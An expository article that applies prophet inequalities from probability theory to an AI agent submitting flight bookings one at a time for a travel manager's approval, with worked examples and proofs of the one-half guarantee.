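# Prophet inequalities for AI agents whose actions need human approval

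## What problem does an agent face when it submits actions one at a time for approval?

A prophet inequality is a theorem in probability theory about choosing one option from a sequence. The chooser knows the odds for the options still to come, but sees them one at a time and must take or reject each before seeing the next. The theorem compares the chooser's average result with that of a prophet who knows the whole sequence in advance. In the classical case, the chooser can always achieve an average of at least half the prophet's.

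Krengel and Sucheston raised the question in a three-page note, *Semiamarts and finite values* (1977), and returned to it at length in 1978, both times as part of a more general study of random processes. According to the textbook draft *Prophet Inequalities* by Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2025), the name comes from Krengel and Sucheston's 1977 abstract "How to Bet Against a Prophet".

The idea that a choice may be refused came from research on hiring. In 1975 M. H. Smith studied an employer who interviews applicants one by one and whose offers each have the same known chance of acceptance. *Asymptotic Rounding Laws for Optimal Thresholds in Secretary Problems* (2026) restates Smith's solution: pass over an initial share of the applicants, then make an offer to each one who is better than all earlier applicants, until somebody accepts. For a long list, that share is about 37% if offers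 are always accepted but a quarter if they are accepted half the time, so an employer who expects refusals should start making offers sooner.

An AI agent (a program that chooses and takes a series of actions to complete a task) can face the same kind of choice when a person has to approve the actions it proposes.

### A cancelled flight

An engineer has to be at a customer's plant in Oslo by nine tomorrow morning, but the airline has cancelled her flight tonight and rebooked her for noon tomorrow. Her company's AI agent looks for an earlier flight. Tonight's other flights are full, so seats open up one at a time as passengers cancel, and each is taken within minutes. The agent can search on its own, but a travel manager has to approve any purchase. We assume for now that the manager answers immediately and never tires of the questions.

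The agent values each seat in euros, as the worth of the earlier arrival to the company minus the fare. If the night ends with no purchase, the engineer takes the noon flight and the value is zero. A seat that would leave the company worse off than that also counts as zero, since the agent never has to submit it.

One evening might go like this:

| Seat, in order of arrival | Value | Would the manager approve it? | Approved value |
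|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €150 | yes | €150 |
| 2 | €400 | no | €0 |
| 3 | €250 | yes | €250 |
| 4 | €90 | yes | €90 |
| 5 | €320 | yes | €320 |

The agent never sees this whole table. When seat 3 appears, the agent knows only the values of seats 1 to 3 and the manager's answers on any earlier seats it submitted.

Suppose the agent submits every seat. The manager approves seat 1, the search ends, and the company gains €150. If the agent instead submits only seats worth €200 or more, it skips seat 1 and submits seat 2, which the manager refuses because he or she doesn't trust the connection. The agent then submits seat 3, and the company gains €250. With a minimum of €300, the agent would have done even better by getting seat 5. But if seat 5 never appears, the engineer is left on the noon flight.

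The agent lost nothing when the manager refused seat 2, because it could keep searching. Approval of a mediocre seat would be worse, because it would end the search and rule out every later seat. So the agent can't leave all the judgment to the reviewer, even one who answers instantly and for free.

### The sequence of events

The agent finds $n$ candidates, which are actions it may submit. Candidate $i$ has a non-negative value $X_i$ and an approval $A_i$, which is 1 if the reviewer would accept the candidate and 0 if not. The search runs as follows.

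1. Candidate $i$ arrives and the agent sees $X_i$.
2. The agent submits the candidate or lets it go. A candidate it lets go is gone for good.
3. If the agent submits, it learns $A_i$. Approval ends the search, and the agent's result is $X_i$. Rejection sends the agent on to candidate $i+1$.
4. If the candidates run out before the reviewer approves one, the result is zero.

This is the model of Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Prophet Inequalities with Delayed and Uncertain Acceptance*, with the waiting time for an answer set to zero. Their example is a student who visits flats one after another and applies to landlords who may turn her down. Perez-Salazar, Singh and Toriello (2021), in *Robust Online Selection with Uncertain Offer Acceptance*, study nearly the same process for a website that decides when to show a visitor an advertisement the visitor may not click. In their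 model, the decision-maker learns only how each candidate ranks against the earlier ones, whereas the flight agent sees an actual number.

Before the search starts, the agent also knows the probability distribution of every $X_i$, such as how likely a seat is to be worth €100 or €400, and the probability $p_i$ that the manager would approve each candidate. It doesn't know in advance what the actual values or the manager's decisions will be. Treating the manager's decision as the flip of a coin with a known bias is a crude model of a person, but it gives the analysis a starting point.

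Martinez and colleagues further assume that all these quantities are independent, which means that knowing some of them does not change the odds for the rest. Finding a good seat at eight o'clock does not change the chance of finding one at nine, and a refusal at eight does not change the chance of approval at nine. The value of a seat also does not affect its own chance of approval. The assumption fails if, for example, the manager refuses seat 2 because the travel budget has run out. She will then refuse seats 3 to 5 too, and an agent that relies on its original odds will keep submitting in vain.

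The problem is difficult because the choice in step 2 is irrevocable. Correa and colleagues show that the best possible policy is easy to describe when acceptance is certain. The agent should take the last candidate whatever its value, because there is nothing left to wait for, so its expected result there is that candidate's average value. One step earlier, the agent should take the candidate in hand if it is worth more than that average, and otherwise move on. Working backwards in this way gives a threshold for every position, equal to what the agent can expect from carrying on. The agent can therefore calculate what to do, but to measure how much it loses by not knowing the future, it needs something to compare its result with.

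### The prophet and the guarantee

The usual comparison is with a prophet, whom Krengel and Sucheston (1987), in *Prophet Compared to Gambler*, define as "a player with complete foresight". They call the ordinary chooser a gambler, who knows only the past and the present. When actions need approval, the prophet knows every value and every approval beforehand. It can't overrule the manager, but it can wait for the best seat she would approve and obtain the largest approved value, $\max_i A_i X_i$, which is €320 in the table.

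Comparing single evenings would mostly measure luck, so the theory compares expected values. An expected value is the average result over very many repetitions with the same odds: a seat that is worth €1,200 with a chance of one in ten, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of €120. For one instance, meaning one complete list of value distributions and approval probabilities, the comparison is the ratio

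$$\frac{E[\text{agent's value}]}{E[\max_i A_i X_i]}.$$

The guarantee, known as the competitive ratio, is the lowest value this ratio can take across all instances the model allows.

So a guarantee of one half means that the agent's average is at least half of the prophet's, even if an adversary picks the distributions and approval probabilities to make the agent do as badly as possible by comparison. In many instances the agent does much better. Correa and colleagues give one with two candidates, each equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, where every choice is accepted. With values in hundreds of euros, the agent takes the first seat if it is worth €200 and otherwise takes the second, which brings in €175 on average. The prophet also averages €175, so foresight gives no advantage in this instance.

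The guarantee of one half applies to the agent's average result, not to its result on any particular evening. The following example is adapted from *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio* (Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues, 2022), with amounts in euros and a manager who approves everything. The first seat is certainly worth €100. The second is the long shot from above, worth €1,200 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The prophet takes the €1,200 when it comes and the €100 when it doesn't, for an average of €210. A standard rule sets the agent's bar at half the prophet's average, here €105, so the agent drops the €100 seat and waits for the second one. It ends with nothing nine evenings out of ten, but its average is €120, or 57% of the prophet's, which meets the guarantee.

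An agent that always takes the first seat averages €100, less than half of the prophet's €210, but most engineers would still prefer it. Ezra and colleagues propose calculating the ratio for each search separately and then averaging the ratios. On that measure, the agent that takes the first seat scores about 0.91 and the waiting agent scores 0.10. However, the measure can hide a large shortfall in average value. If the long shot were worth €10,000, taking the first seat would still score about 0.9, even though it would average €100 against the prophet's roughly €1,090.

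The right measure depends on who bears the bad evenings. A company that rebooks hundreds of travellers a year can reasonably care about the average, since an occasional €1,200 makes up for the nights that came to nothing. The stranded engineer has only one evening, so other people's good results don't make up for a bad one. The usual prophet inequalities guarantee a result on average, not on any particular evening.

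### When there is anything to stop

Mathematicians call a task like this a stopping problem, meaning that the only real decision is when to end a sequence. The flight search qualifies because the agent needs only one flight, the candidates expire, and their values can all be compared on one scale. Not every agent that asks for permission faces a stopping problem.

The agent faces this problem only when approvals draw on something scarce. If it looks for unused software subscriptions to cancel, approval of one cancellation doesn't prevent the others, and the company's gain is the sum of everything the manager approves. The agent should then submit every candidate worth more than zero. It gets what a prophet would get, without needing a threshold or knowing the odds. A coding agent that asks before it runs each command is mostly in this position too, because approval of one command rarely prevents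 it from running the next. But if four engineers are stranded and the company needs four seats, each mediocre purchase again takes a place that a better one could have had. Correa and colleagues list this case, with up to $k$ choices instead of one, among the standard extensions of the theory.

Expiry matters just as much. If the seats stayed available, the agent could collect all five, submit them from most to least valuable, and stop at the first approval. It would get seat 5, which is also the prophet's choice.

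Real flight offers fall somewhere in between. Offers from Duffel, a flight-booking service, typically expire within 30 minutes, according to its documentation page *Offers*. After that, an attempt to book returns an error and the search has to start again, according to Duffel's *What happens when an offer expires*. Even before an offer expires, its time limit guarantees neither the price nor the seat, according to *Time Limits*, a page of an airline data standard. Still, half an hour is long enough to compare several offers, and an ordinary flight search returns many at once, so the agent can rank them. The stopping problem applies to seats that come and go one after another, which is why the running case has full flights and single cancellations.

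The last requirement is a single numerical scale, because a threshold rule submits a candidate exactly when its value reaches a fixed number. If one seat arrives earlier, another is cheaper and a third is refundable, and nobody can say how much money an hour is worth, then "the best seat" has no definite meaning and neither does the prophet's result. A ranking would identify the best seat, and it is enough for Smith's employer, who wants the best applicant or nothing. But a ratio such as half of the prophet's value makes sense only if values can be averaged and divided.

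The ratio of the agent's average to the prophet's also depends on where zero is set. Switching from euros to dollars leaves the ratio unchanged because it multiplies both averages by the same factor, but adding a constant to both can change it a lot. In the long-shot example, the agent averaged €120 and the prophet €210. If the company's accountant also counts the trip itself as worth €1,000, whichever flight the engineer takes, the averages become €1,120 and €1,210. The agent then achieves 93% of the prophet's result instead of 57%, even though the bookings are the same and the engineer still takes the noon flight nine times out of ten. Zero therefore always means here what the agent has when the search ends without an approval.

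## Why can the agent secure half of what a prophet gets, and no more?

Suppose for now that the travel manager approves every seat. The agent then gets any seat it submits, and the flight search becomes the classical problem, in which only the values are uncertain.

### The theorem

Suppose independent, non-negative values $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with known distributions arrive in a fixed order. Let the prophet's average, $M = E[\max_i X_i]$, be finite. Then the agent has a rule that earns at least $M/2$ on average.

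The agent achieves this with the standard rule from the long-shot example. It sets its threshold at $t = M/2$ and submits the first candidate worth at least $t$.

The number of candidates does not appear in the bound, so the guarantee is the same for two seats as for two thousand. The agent uses the distributions only to calculate $M$, so it doesn't need to know the order of the seats or which distribution the current one came from. *Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2012) even lets an adversary pick each next candidate after seeing all the earlier values. The same proof works as long as the adversary can't see the values still to come.

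### The proof

The agent may stop at a poor seat if the threshold $t$ is low, or end with nothing if it is high. The proof shows that these two risks balance at $t = M/2$.

Let $q$ be the probability that no candidate reaches $t$. We split what the agent earns into a baseline of $t$ and an excess over $t$, following the textbook by Correa and colleagues. If the threshold is €200, a €300 seat gives a baseline of €200 and an excess of €100.

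The baseline is easy. The agent gets it whenever at least one candidate reaches the threshold, so on average it is worth exactly $(1-q)\,t$.

For the excess, write $(X_i - t)^+$ for the amount by which candidate $i$ exceeds the threshold, or zero if it falls short. The agent collects this amount only if it is still searching when candidate $i$ arrives, which means that every earlier candidate fell short. The average excess is therefore

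$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(X_1 < t, \dots, X_{i-1} < t)\; E[(X_i - t)^+].$$

Whether the agent is still searching depends only on the earlier values, which are independent of $X_i$, so we may multiply the probability by the expectation. *4.5 Proofs of the basic Prophet Inequality* (Ma, 2025) identifies this as the crucial step. If a run of poor seats made a good one less likely, the multiplication would be wrong and the guarantee could fail.

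Three inequalities finish the job:

$$\sum_{i} P(X_1 < t, \dots, X_{i-1} < t)\, E[(X_i - t)^+] \;\ge\; q \sum_i E[(X_i - t)^+] \;\ge\; q\, E\big[\max_i (X_i - t)^+\big] \;\ge\; q\,(M - t).$$

- On an evening when no candidate at all reaches $t$, the candidates before $i$ certainly don't. So the agent is still searching at candidate $i$ with probability at least $q$.
- A sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as the largest of them.
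- The largest excess is at least the best value minus $t$, and the best value averages $M$.

Adding the baseline gives

$$E[\text{agent's value}] \;\ge\; (1-q)\,t + q\,(M - t).$$

If $t = M/2$, then $M - t$ is also $M/2$, so the right-hand side is $M/2$ for every $q$. If $q$ is small, the agent nearly always collects the baseline, and if $q$ is large, it is nearly always still searching when an exceptional seat turns up.

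The bound also covers an agent that slightly misestimates $M$. The right-hand side is a weighted average of $t$ and $M - t$, so it is at least the smaller of the two. An agent that overestimates $M$ by 20% sets its threshold at $0.6M$ and still secures 40% of the prophet's average.

Bayrak, Pınar and Vohra (2026), in *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming*, derive the bound another way, by letting the agent make each of the prophet's choices half as often. In the earlier long-shot example, a certain €100 seat is followed by a seat worth €1,200 one time in ten. The prophet takes the first seat on 90% of evenings and the second on 10%. The agent can use a random draw to take the first seat on 45% of evenings. That leaves it free on the other 55%, which is enough to take the €1,200 seat on 5% of all evenings. Its average is €45 plus €60, or €105, which is half of the prophet's €210.

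This works in general because the prophet takes at most one candidate. An agent that copies half of the prophet's choices has used up its own choice at most half the time, so it is free at least half the time when any given candidate arrives. Because the candidates' values are independent, this holds even when that candidate turns out to be valuable. The plain threshold of €105 is still a better way to run a search, since it averaged €120 in the same example.

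### Why no rule does better

Now let the first seat be worth exactly 1. The second is worth $1/\varepsilon$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise nothing.

The second seat's average value is $\varepsilon \cdot 1/\varepsilon = 1$. The agent therefore averages 1 if it takes the first seat and 1 if it waits. Tossing a coin between the two doesn't help either, as Esfandiari, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2015), in *Prophet Secretary*, note, because any mixture of 1 and 1 is still 1. The prophet takes the long shot when it pays and the safe seat when it doesn't, and averages

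$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + (1 - \varepsilon) \cdot 1 = 2 - \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the sure option pays €100 and the long shot pays €1,000 with probability one in ten. The prophet averages €190 and the agent €100, so the agent gets about 53% of what the prophet gets. If the long shot instead pays €10,000 with probability one in a hundred, the prophet averages €199 and the agent's share falls to 50.3%. The share stays slightly above half in each case, but for any guarantee above half, a small enough probability $\varepsilon$ of the long shot paying out brings the agent's share below it.

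The first seat carries no information about the second, so the agent has to give up one source of value to get the other, while the prophet gets almost the full average of both. No rule can fix that, so better guarantees need extra assumptions, such as that all the seats have the same distribution.

### Three seats, two rules

The proof gives away a lot, so on an ordinary instance the agent should do better than half. Suppose three seats come up in this order:

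| Seat | Possible values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €180 or €300, equally likely | €240 |
| 2 | €0 or €400, equally likely | €200 |
| 3 | €640 with probability 1/4, otherwise €80 | €220 |

The prophet takes seat 3 when it is worth €640, which adds €160 to the average. On half of the remaining evenings it gets €400 from seat 2, which adds €150. On the other evenings it takes seat 1, which adds €90. So $M$ is €400 and the threshold is €200.

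With that threshold, the agent takes seat 1 on the half of evenings when it is worth €300. It takes seat 2 on a quarter of evenings, seat 3 on one evening in sixteen, and nothing on the remaining three in sixteen. The three seats contribute €150, €100 and €40 to its average, which is €290, or 72.5% of the prophet's.

The proof guarantees only €200 of the agent's €290. The €290 consists of €162.50 from the baseline and €127.50 of excess, but the inequalities guarantee only €37.50 of that excess. Most of the difference comes from the first inequality, which counts the excess as if the agent looked at each seat on only three evenings in sixteen, although the agent looks at seat 1 every evening.

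We find the best possible rule by working backwards as before, a method called backward induction. At seat 3 the agent takes whatever comes and expects €220. At seat 2 it should therefore accept only more than €220, so it takes the €400 when it can and otherwise moves on. Its expected value at seat 2 is half of €400 plus half of €220, or €310. At seat 1 it should accept only more than €310, which seat 1 never offers, so the best rule always skips that seat. The rule averages €310, or 77.5% of the prophet's result.

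| | Minimum at seat 1 | Minimum at seat 2 | Minimum at seat 3 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | €200 | €200 | €200 | €290 |
| Best rule | €310 | €220 | none | €310 |
| Prophet | – | – | – | €400 |

The fixed threshold costs the agent €20 on average. It loses €15 of that by mistakenly refusing an €80 seat at the end of the night, when the alternative is nothing. An agent that keeps the threshold but always takes the last seat averages €305. The other €5 is lost by accepting €300 at seat 1 when waiting is worth €310.

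In general, let $J_i$ be what the agent expects under the best rule when candidate $i$ is about to arrive, with $J_{n+1} = 0$. Then

$$J_i = E[\max(X_i, J_{i+1})],$$

and the agent accepts candidate $i$ when $X_i$ is at least $J_{i+1}$. The best rule must earn at least $M/2$, since it can't do worse than a fixed threshold. Ma also gives a direct proof. Subtracting $J_{i+1}$ from both sides gives $J_i - J_{i+1} = E[(X_i - J_{i+1})^+]$. When we add this up over all the candidates, everything on the left cancels except $J_1$. And because $J_1$ is the largest of the $J_i$,

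$$J_1 = \sum_i E[(X_i - J_{i+1})^+] \;\ge\; \sum_i E[(X_i - J_1)^+] \;\ge\; M - J_1.$$

So $2J_1 \ge M$. Put differently, perfect foresight adds at most as much again as the agent can already expect.

A fixed threshold is useful even though the best rule is easy to compute, mainly because it requires less information. Backward induction needs every distribution and the order of arrival, but an agent waiting for cancellations may not know which seat will open next or how good it is likely to be. A fixed threshold needs only an estimate of how good the best seat of the night will be.

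When the candidates are people, fairness is also a concern. Arsenis and Kleinberg (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities*, point out that under a falling minimum, a middling applicant has no chance in an early interview but might get the job in a late one. A constant minimum removes that difference, although a strong applicant interviewed late may still find the job filled.

### How the half was found

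Krengel and Sucheston showed that the best possible guarantee lies between a quarter and a half, and they credited D. J. H. Garling with proving that it is exactly a half. This is why some authors attach all three names to the theorem. One of the earliest proofs, which Correa and colleagues reproduce, replaces the candidates step by step with a certain value and a long shot. No step improves the agent's ratio, and the process continues until only the two-seat example above is left.

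The first simple threshold came from Samuel-Cahn (1984), in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*. It is the median of the best value, the number that the night's best seat is as likely to beat as to miss. The bound from the proof shows why this works. With $q = 1/2$,

$$(1-q)\,t + q\,(M-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}t + \tfrac{1}{2}(M-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}M,$$

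and now it is $t$ that cancels. With half the expected maximum, the agent needn't know $q$. With the median, it needn't know $M$.

There may be no median threshold with exactly even odds. In the three-seat example, the best seat is worth at least €400 with probability 5/8 and more than €400 with probability 1/4, so no threshold gives exactly one half. Samuel-Cahn considered two versions of the median rule, one that accepts any value at or above the median and one that accepts only values above it. Both accept the last candidate if they reach it. At least one of the two always secures half of what the prophet gets. In the example, the first averages €310, as good as the best rule, and the second averages €220, so both exceed the required €200.

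Kleinberg and Weinberg (2012) used half of the expected maximum, $M/2$, as the threshold, which also appears in earlier work by Rinott and Samuel-Cahn (1987) and Wittmann (1995). They thought Samuel-Cahn's proof was more elegant, but their own extends to problems where the agent may choose several candidates. They suggest imagining a second round after each decision, in which all the values are drawn again and the agent chooses with full foresight but receives only half the value. An agent that still has its choice would expect $M/2$ from that round, so it should give up its choice only for a candidate worth at least $M/2$.

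### One equation for every threshold

In *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities*, Correa, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) derive all of these results from a single differential equation. They fix the distribution of the best value, which also fixes the prophet's average, and then look for the instance that is worst for an agent with a fixed threshold.

We scale the values to lie between 0 and 1. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the best value is at most $t$, and let $f$ be its density. To build the worst instance, we cut the range into very thin slices. Each slice contributes one candidate, which is worth either that slice's value or nothing, and the candidates arrive in rising order of slice. We choose the probabilities so that the best value keeps the distribution $F$. Each candidate is then unlikely to be worth anything, and the agent never gets a smaller value to fall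 back on at the end.

Let $V(t)$ be the agent's average in this instance with threshold $t$, and suppose that the agent raises the threshold by a tiny amount $dt$. Only one decision changes, the one about the candidate worth $t$, which pays off with probability $\frac{f(t)}{F(t)}\,dt$. Before, the agent would have taken $t$. Now it moves on and expects $V(t)$ instead. Therefore

$$V'(t) = \big(V(t) - t\big)\,\frac{f(t)}{F(t)}, \qquad V(1) = 0,$$

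and the solution is

$$V(t) = t - F(t)\left(1 - \int_t^1 \frac{du}{F(u)}\right).$$

Raising the threshold $t$ increases the agent's expected reward $V(t)$ as long as $V(t) > t$. The best threshold $t^*$ therefore satisfies $V(t^*) = t^*$, or equivalently $\int_{t^*}^1 du/F(u) = 1$. At $t^*$, the lowest value the agent accepts equals what it expects to get by continuing, as in backward induction.

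Suppose the night's best seat is equally likely to be worth anything from €0 to €1,000. In units of €1,000, $F(u) = u$ and the solution is $V(t) = -t \ln t$. The prophet averages €500. A threshold at the median (€500) or at half the expected maximum (€250) secures about €347. The best threshold is $1/e$ of the range, about €368, and secures the same amount. So for this distribution of the best seat, the agent can always get about 74% of the prophet's average, however the individual seats' values are distributed.

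The curve $V(t)$ rises to a single peak and then falls. Since both the median and half the expected maximum secure at least $M/2$, every threshold between them does too. The equation also covers a threshold drawn at random from the distribution of the best value. The derivative of $V(t)F(t)$ is $2V(t)f(t) - t f(t)$, and $V(t)F(t)$ is zero at both ends of the range. Integrating therefore gives

$$\int_0^1 V(t) f(t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^1 t f(t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}M.$$

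In the worst instance, a random threshold earns exactly half.

The agent can guarantee more than half if it knows a ceiling on the values. With the ceiling set to 1 and $M$ as the prophet's average, Correa, Fichtl and colleagues recover an older bound by which the best fixed threshold earns at least $1 - \sqrt{1 - M}$ on average. If no seat can be worth more than €1,000 and the prophet averages €900, the agent averages at least €684, compared with the €450 that the half guarantee would give. The bound also implies that the agent's average trails the prophet's by at most a quarter of the ceiling, here €250, which Hill and Kertz first proved in 1981. When $M$ is tiny compared with the ceiling, $1 - \sqrt{1 - M}$ is close to $M/2$, so knowing the ceiling barely helps. This is the case in the two-seat example, where the long shot is worth many times the prophet's average.

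## Does the half survive when each submission is approved only with some probability?

The half survives as long as the manager answers at once and her answers are independent of one another and of the seats' values. The agent can still average at least half of what the prophet gets, even though the prophet now foresees every approval as well as every value. Martinez and colleagues prove this by turning a search with refusals into one without them.

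The approved values $Y_i = A_i X_i$ are non-negative, and they are independent because the values $X_i$ and approvals $A_i$ are. The prophet gets the largest $Y_i$, so by the classical theorem, a chooser who sees each $Y_i$ on arrival can secure half of $E[\max_i Y_i]$.

However, the flight agent sees only $X_i$ on arrival. So we compare it with an agent that has a preview, which also learns whether the manager would approve each seat as that seat appears. The preview gives this agent no extra information about later seats, and it doesn't help.

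### The same seat every evening

If both agents use the same threshold $t > 0$, they end up with the same candidate. The agent with the preview takes the first candidate whose approved value is at least $t$, meaning the first one that is worth at least $t$ and that the manager is willing to approve. The ordinary agent also gets this candidate, because it submits each candidate worth at least $t$ until the manager approves one.

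In the five-seat example, with a minimum of €200, the agent with the preview skips the €400 seat because it knows that seat would be rejected. The ordinary agent submits the €400 seat and is rejected. Both then take the €250 seat.

The two agents get the same result every evening, not just on average, whatever the odds of approval and even if the manager's decisions depend on one another. We need independence only for the classical theorem, which shows that a well-chosen threshold earns half of the prophet's average.

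Kleinberg and Weinberg let an adversary choose the order of the candidates, and here that adversary may also react to the manager's answers. An agent that switches from flights to night trains after two refusals therefore keeps its guarantee, as long as the refusals don't change the odds for any candidate it hasn't seen yet.

### The best rule gains nothing from a preview either

A fixed threshold makes little use of information, so perhaps a cleverer rule could profit from the preview. To check, let $V_i$ be what the ordinary agent expects under its best rule when candidate $i$ is about to arrive, with $V_{n+1} = 0$. If it lets the candidate go, it expects $V_{i+1}$. If it submits, it gets $X_i$ with probability $p_i$ and otherwise carries on, so

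$$V_i = E\big[\max\big(V_{i+1},\; p_i X_i + (1-p_i)V_{i+1}\big)\big].$$

The agent with the preview faces the classical problem with $Y_i$ in place of $X_i$. Its expected result $J_i$ therefore follows the classical recursion, again with $J_{n+1} = 0$:

$$J_i = E[\max(Y_i, J_{i+1})].$$

Suppose the two agents expect the same amount $v$ from the candidates after $i$. This is certainly true at the last candidate, where $v$ is zero. Submitting is worth $p_i X_i + (1-p_i)v$, which is the same as $v + p_i(X_i - v)$. The ordinary agent submits only when that is at least $v$, so for a given $X_i$ it expects

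$$v + p_i (X_i - v)^+.$$

With probability $1-p_i$, the agent with the preview sees an approved value of zero and moves on with $v$. With probability $p_i$, it can have the candidate, and it picks the larger of $X_i$ and $v$, which is $v + (X_i - v)^+$. The average is again $v + p_i(X_i - v)^+$. The two agents therefore also have the same expected value at candidate $i$, and repeating this step back to the first candidate gives $V_1 = J_1$. Martinez and colleagues give a more general form of this proof, in which $p_i$ may vary with the candidate's value.

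We can also see this without the algebra. If a seat is worth less than the agent expects from carrying on, both agents skip it. If it is worth more and the manager would approve it, both take it. If it is worth more but she would refuse it, the agent with the preview skips it and the ordinary agent asks and is refused. Both then have the same seats ahead of them and the same odds, so the ordinary agent loses nothing by asking.

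In this formula, the probability $p_i$ affects how much the agent gains by submitting candidate $i$, but not whether it gains. If carrying on is worth €390, the agent should submit a €400 seat even when the manager approves such seats only one time in fifty. Its decision should depend instead on the approval odds of later seats, because they determine what carrying on is worth. The stricter the agent expects the manager to be later, the less choosy it should be now, much as Smith's employer starts making offers sooner when he expects refusals.

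So a tool that perfectly predicted the manager's decision on the current seat would save her some questions, but it wouldn't get the engineer a better flight.

### Where a preview would help

Perez-Salazar and colleagues had already noted that the timing makes no difference in their own model, where the chooser sees only how candidates rank. They also discuss a hiring problem from 1991 in which it does. Mitsushi Tamaki's employer succeeds only by hiring the best of all the applicants who would accept, and he does better if he learns whether each one is available as soon as they arrive. That helps because an employer who knows that the two strongest earlier applicants were unavailable can recognise the third strongest as the one he wants. Otherwise, he never learns whether the applicants he passed over without an offer were available. The flight agent doesn't need this information, since a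 €250 seat is worth €250 whatever the manager would have said about the seats it skipped.

The agent must also be able to ask as often as it likes. Borodin, MacRury and Rakheja (2021), in *Prophet Matching Meets Probing with Commitment*, study problems such as that of an estate agent whose clients come one at a time, may agree to only a few viewings, and buy each house they view with a known probability. They also guarantee half, but half of what someone would get who knows all the clients in advance and still has to find out by trying which sales succeed. Nobody could guarantee a fixed share of what a true prophet, who also knows which sales would succeed, would get. Suppose there is one client, who will view only one of 100 houses, and each house has a 1% chance of suiting her. The estate agent makes a sale 1% of the time. A prophet would make a sale whenever any of the houses suited her,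 which is about 63% of the time. If the client were willing to view all 100 houses, the estate agent would do just as well as the prophet.

The assumption that approvals are independent of one another is less natural for the travel manager than for the flat-hunting student in Martinez and colleagues' example. They justify it by noting that in a large rental market, where the student deals with many landlords, one rejection rarely has anything to do with the next. The flight agent, however, sends every request to the same person.

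### Three candidates and a coin-flipping manager

Suppose the manager approves each submission with probability 1/2, and three seats come up in this order. The amounts are in hundreds of euros.

| Candidate | Value | Approved value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 |
| 2 | 10 or 2, equally likely | 10 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | 20 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0 | 20 with probability 1/10, otherwise 0 |

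We again find the best rule by working backwards. At candidate 3 the agent submits whatever it has, and expects one tenth of 20, or 2.

Waiting at candidate 2 is therefore worth 2. If the seat is worth 10, submitting brings in 10 half the time and leaves the agent waiting otherwise, for an average of 6. If the seat is worth 2, the agent expects 2 whether it submits or waits. The average of 6 and 2 is 4.

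At candidate 1, waiting is worth 4, while submitting the seat worth 6 earns an average of 5 (half of 6 plus half of 4). So the agent submits it, and the best rule earns 5.

The recursion for the agent with the preview gives the same numbers. At candidate 2, its approved value is 10 a quarter of the time, and otherwise it can do no better than the 2 it expects from waiting, so its expected value is again 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. At candidate 1, it gets 6 half the time and otherwise expects 4, so its expected value is also 5.

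The prophet gets 20 on a tenth of evenings, which adds 2 to the average. On a quarter of the remaining evenings it gets 10, which adds 2.25. When neither is available, it gets 6 half the time, which adds 2.025. The evenings when only the seat worth 2 would win approval add 0.225. The prophet averages 6.5 in total, and the best rule earns about 77% of that.

The threshold from the theorem is half of 6.5, or 3.25. An agent with this threshold submits the seats worth 6, 10 and 20 and skips the one worth 2. It gets 6 on half of all evenings, 10 on an eighth and 20 on three in eighty, so its average is also 3 + 1.25 + 0.75 = 5. Skipping the seat worth 2 doesn't lower the average, because waiting for the third candidate is also worth 2.

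### How to set the threshold

The threshold must be half the expected maximum of the approved values. The best seat of the evening averages 10.4 in raw value, so an agent that uses the raw values instead sets its threshold at 5.2.

The mistake does no harm in this example, because a threshold of 5.2 still lets through the seats worth 6, 10 and 20. The threshold is also within the safe range, which runs from 3.25 (half the expected maximum) to 6 (the median of the best approved value).

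Ignoring the chance of approval can be a serious mistake. For example, the first seat might be worth €100 and be certain of approval, while the second is worth €1,000 but has a one in a hundred chance of approval. The best raw value is always €1,000, so an agent that ignores approval sets its threshold at half that, €500. It skips the first seat, submits the second, and averages €10. The prophet averages €109, so the agent gets 9% of the prophet's result, well below half. With the correct threshold of €54.50, half the prophet's average, the agent takes the first seat and gets €100.

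Using raw values can only make the agent too choosy, because an approved value is never higher than the raw one. The possible loss depends on how often the manager says no. If she approves each candidate with probability at least $p$, the prophet could try for the seat with the highest raw value and get it with at least that probability, so the raw average is at most $1/p$ times the correct one. By the bound from the classical proof, the agent still gets at least $1 - \frac{1}{2p}$ of the prophet's average. This guarantee is about 44% if she approves nine in ten candidates and falls to zero if she approves only half.

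An agent may also overcorrect by multiplying each seat's value by its chance of approval before comparing it with the threshold. In the three-candidate example, the first seat would then count as 3, just short of 3.25, so the agent would skip it and earn 4 instead of 5. In other cases the agent earns nothing. Suppose ten seats are worth €100 each and the manager approves each with probability 1/5. The manager would approve at least one on 89% of evenings, so the prophet averages about €89 and the threshold is about €45. But each discounted seat counts as only €20, so the agent never submits any. It would have matched the prophet by submitting every seat.

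Approval should therefore enter the calculation only through the threshold. One threshold makes this especially clear. It is the number $t$ that solves

$$t = \sum_i p_i\, E[(X_i - t)^+],$$

where the right-hand side adds up the average excess of each candidate over $t$, weighted by its chance of approval. Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, credits the classical version to Samuel-Cahn. An agent that uses it doesn't need to work out the distribution of the best approved value, only a sum over the candidates.

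Let $R$ be the sum on the right and $q$ the probability that no approved value reaches $t$. As in the classical proof, the agent earns at least $(1-q)t + qR$ on average. Since $R = t$, this equals $t$ whatever $q$ is. The prophet averages at most $t$ plus the total excess $R$, which is $2t$. In the three-candidate example, $t$ is about 4.05, so the agent earns at least about 4.05 on average, compared with the 3.25 that the theorem guarantees.

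The agent can submit every seat worth more than zero, without calculating anything, if the manager would refuse every such seat on at least half of all evenings. The chance that the agent is still searching when any given seat comes up is then at least one half, so on average it collects at least half of the sum of the seats' average approved values. The prophet gets only one of those values each evening, so its average can't exceed that sum, and the agent averages at least half as much as the prophet.

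### Why doubt about approval doesn't raise the limit

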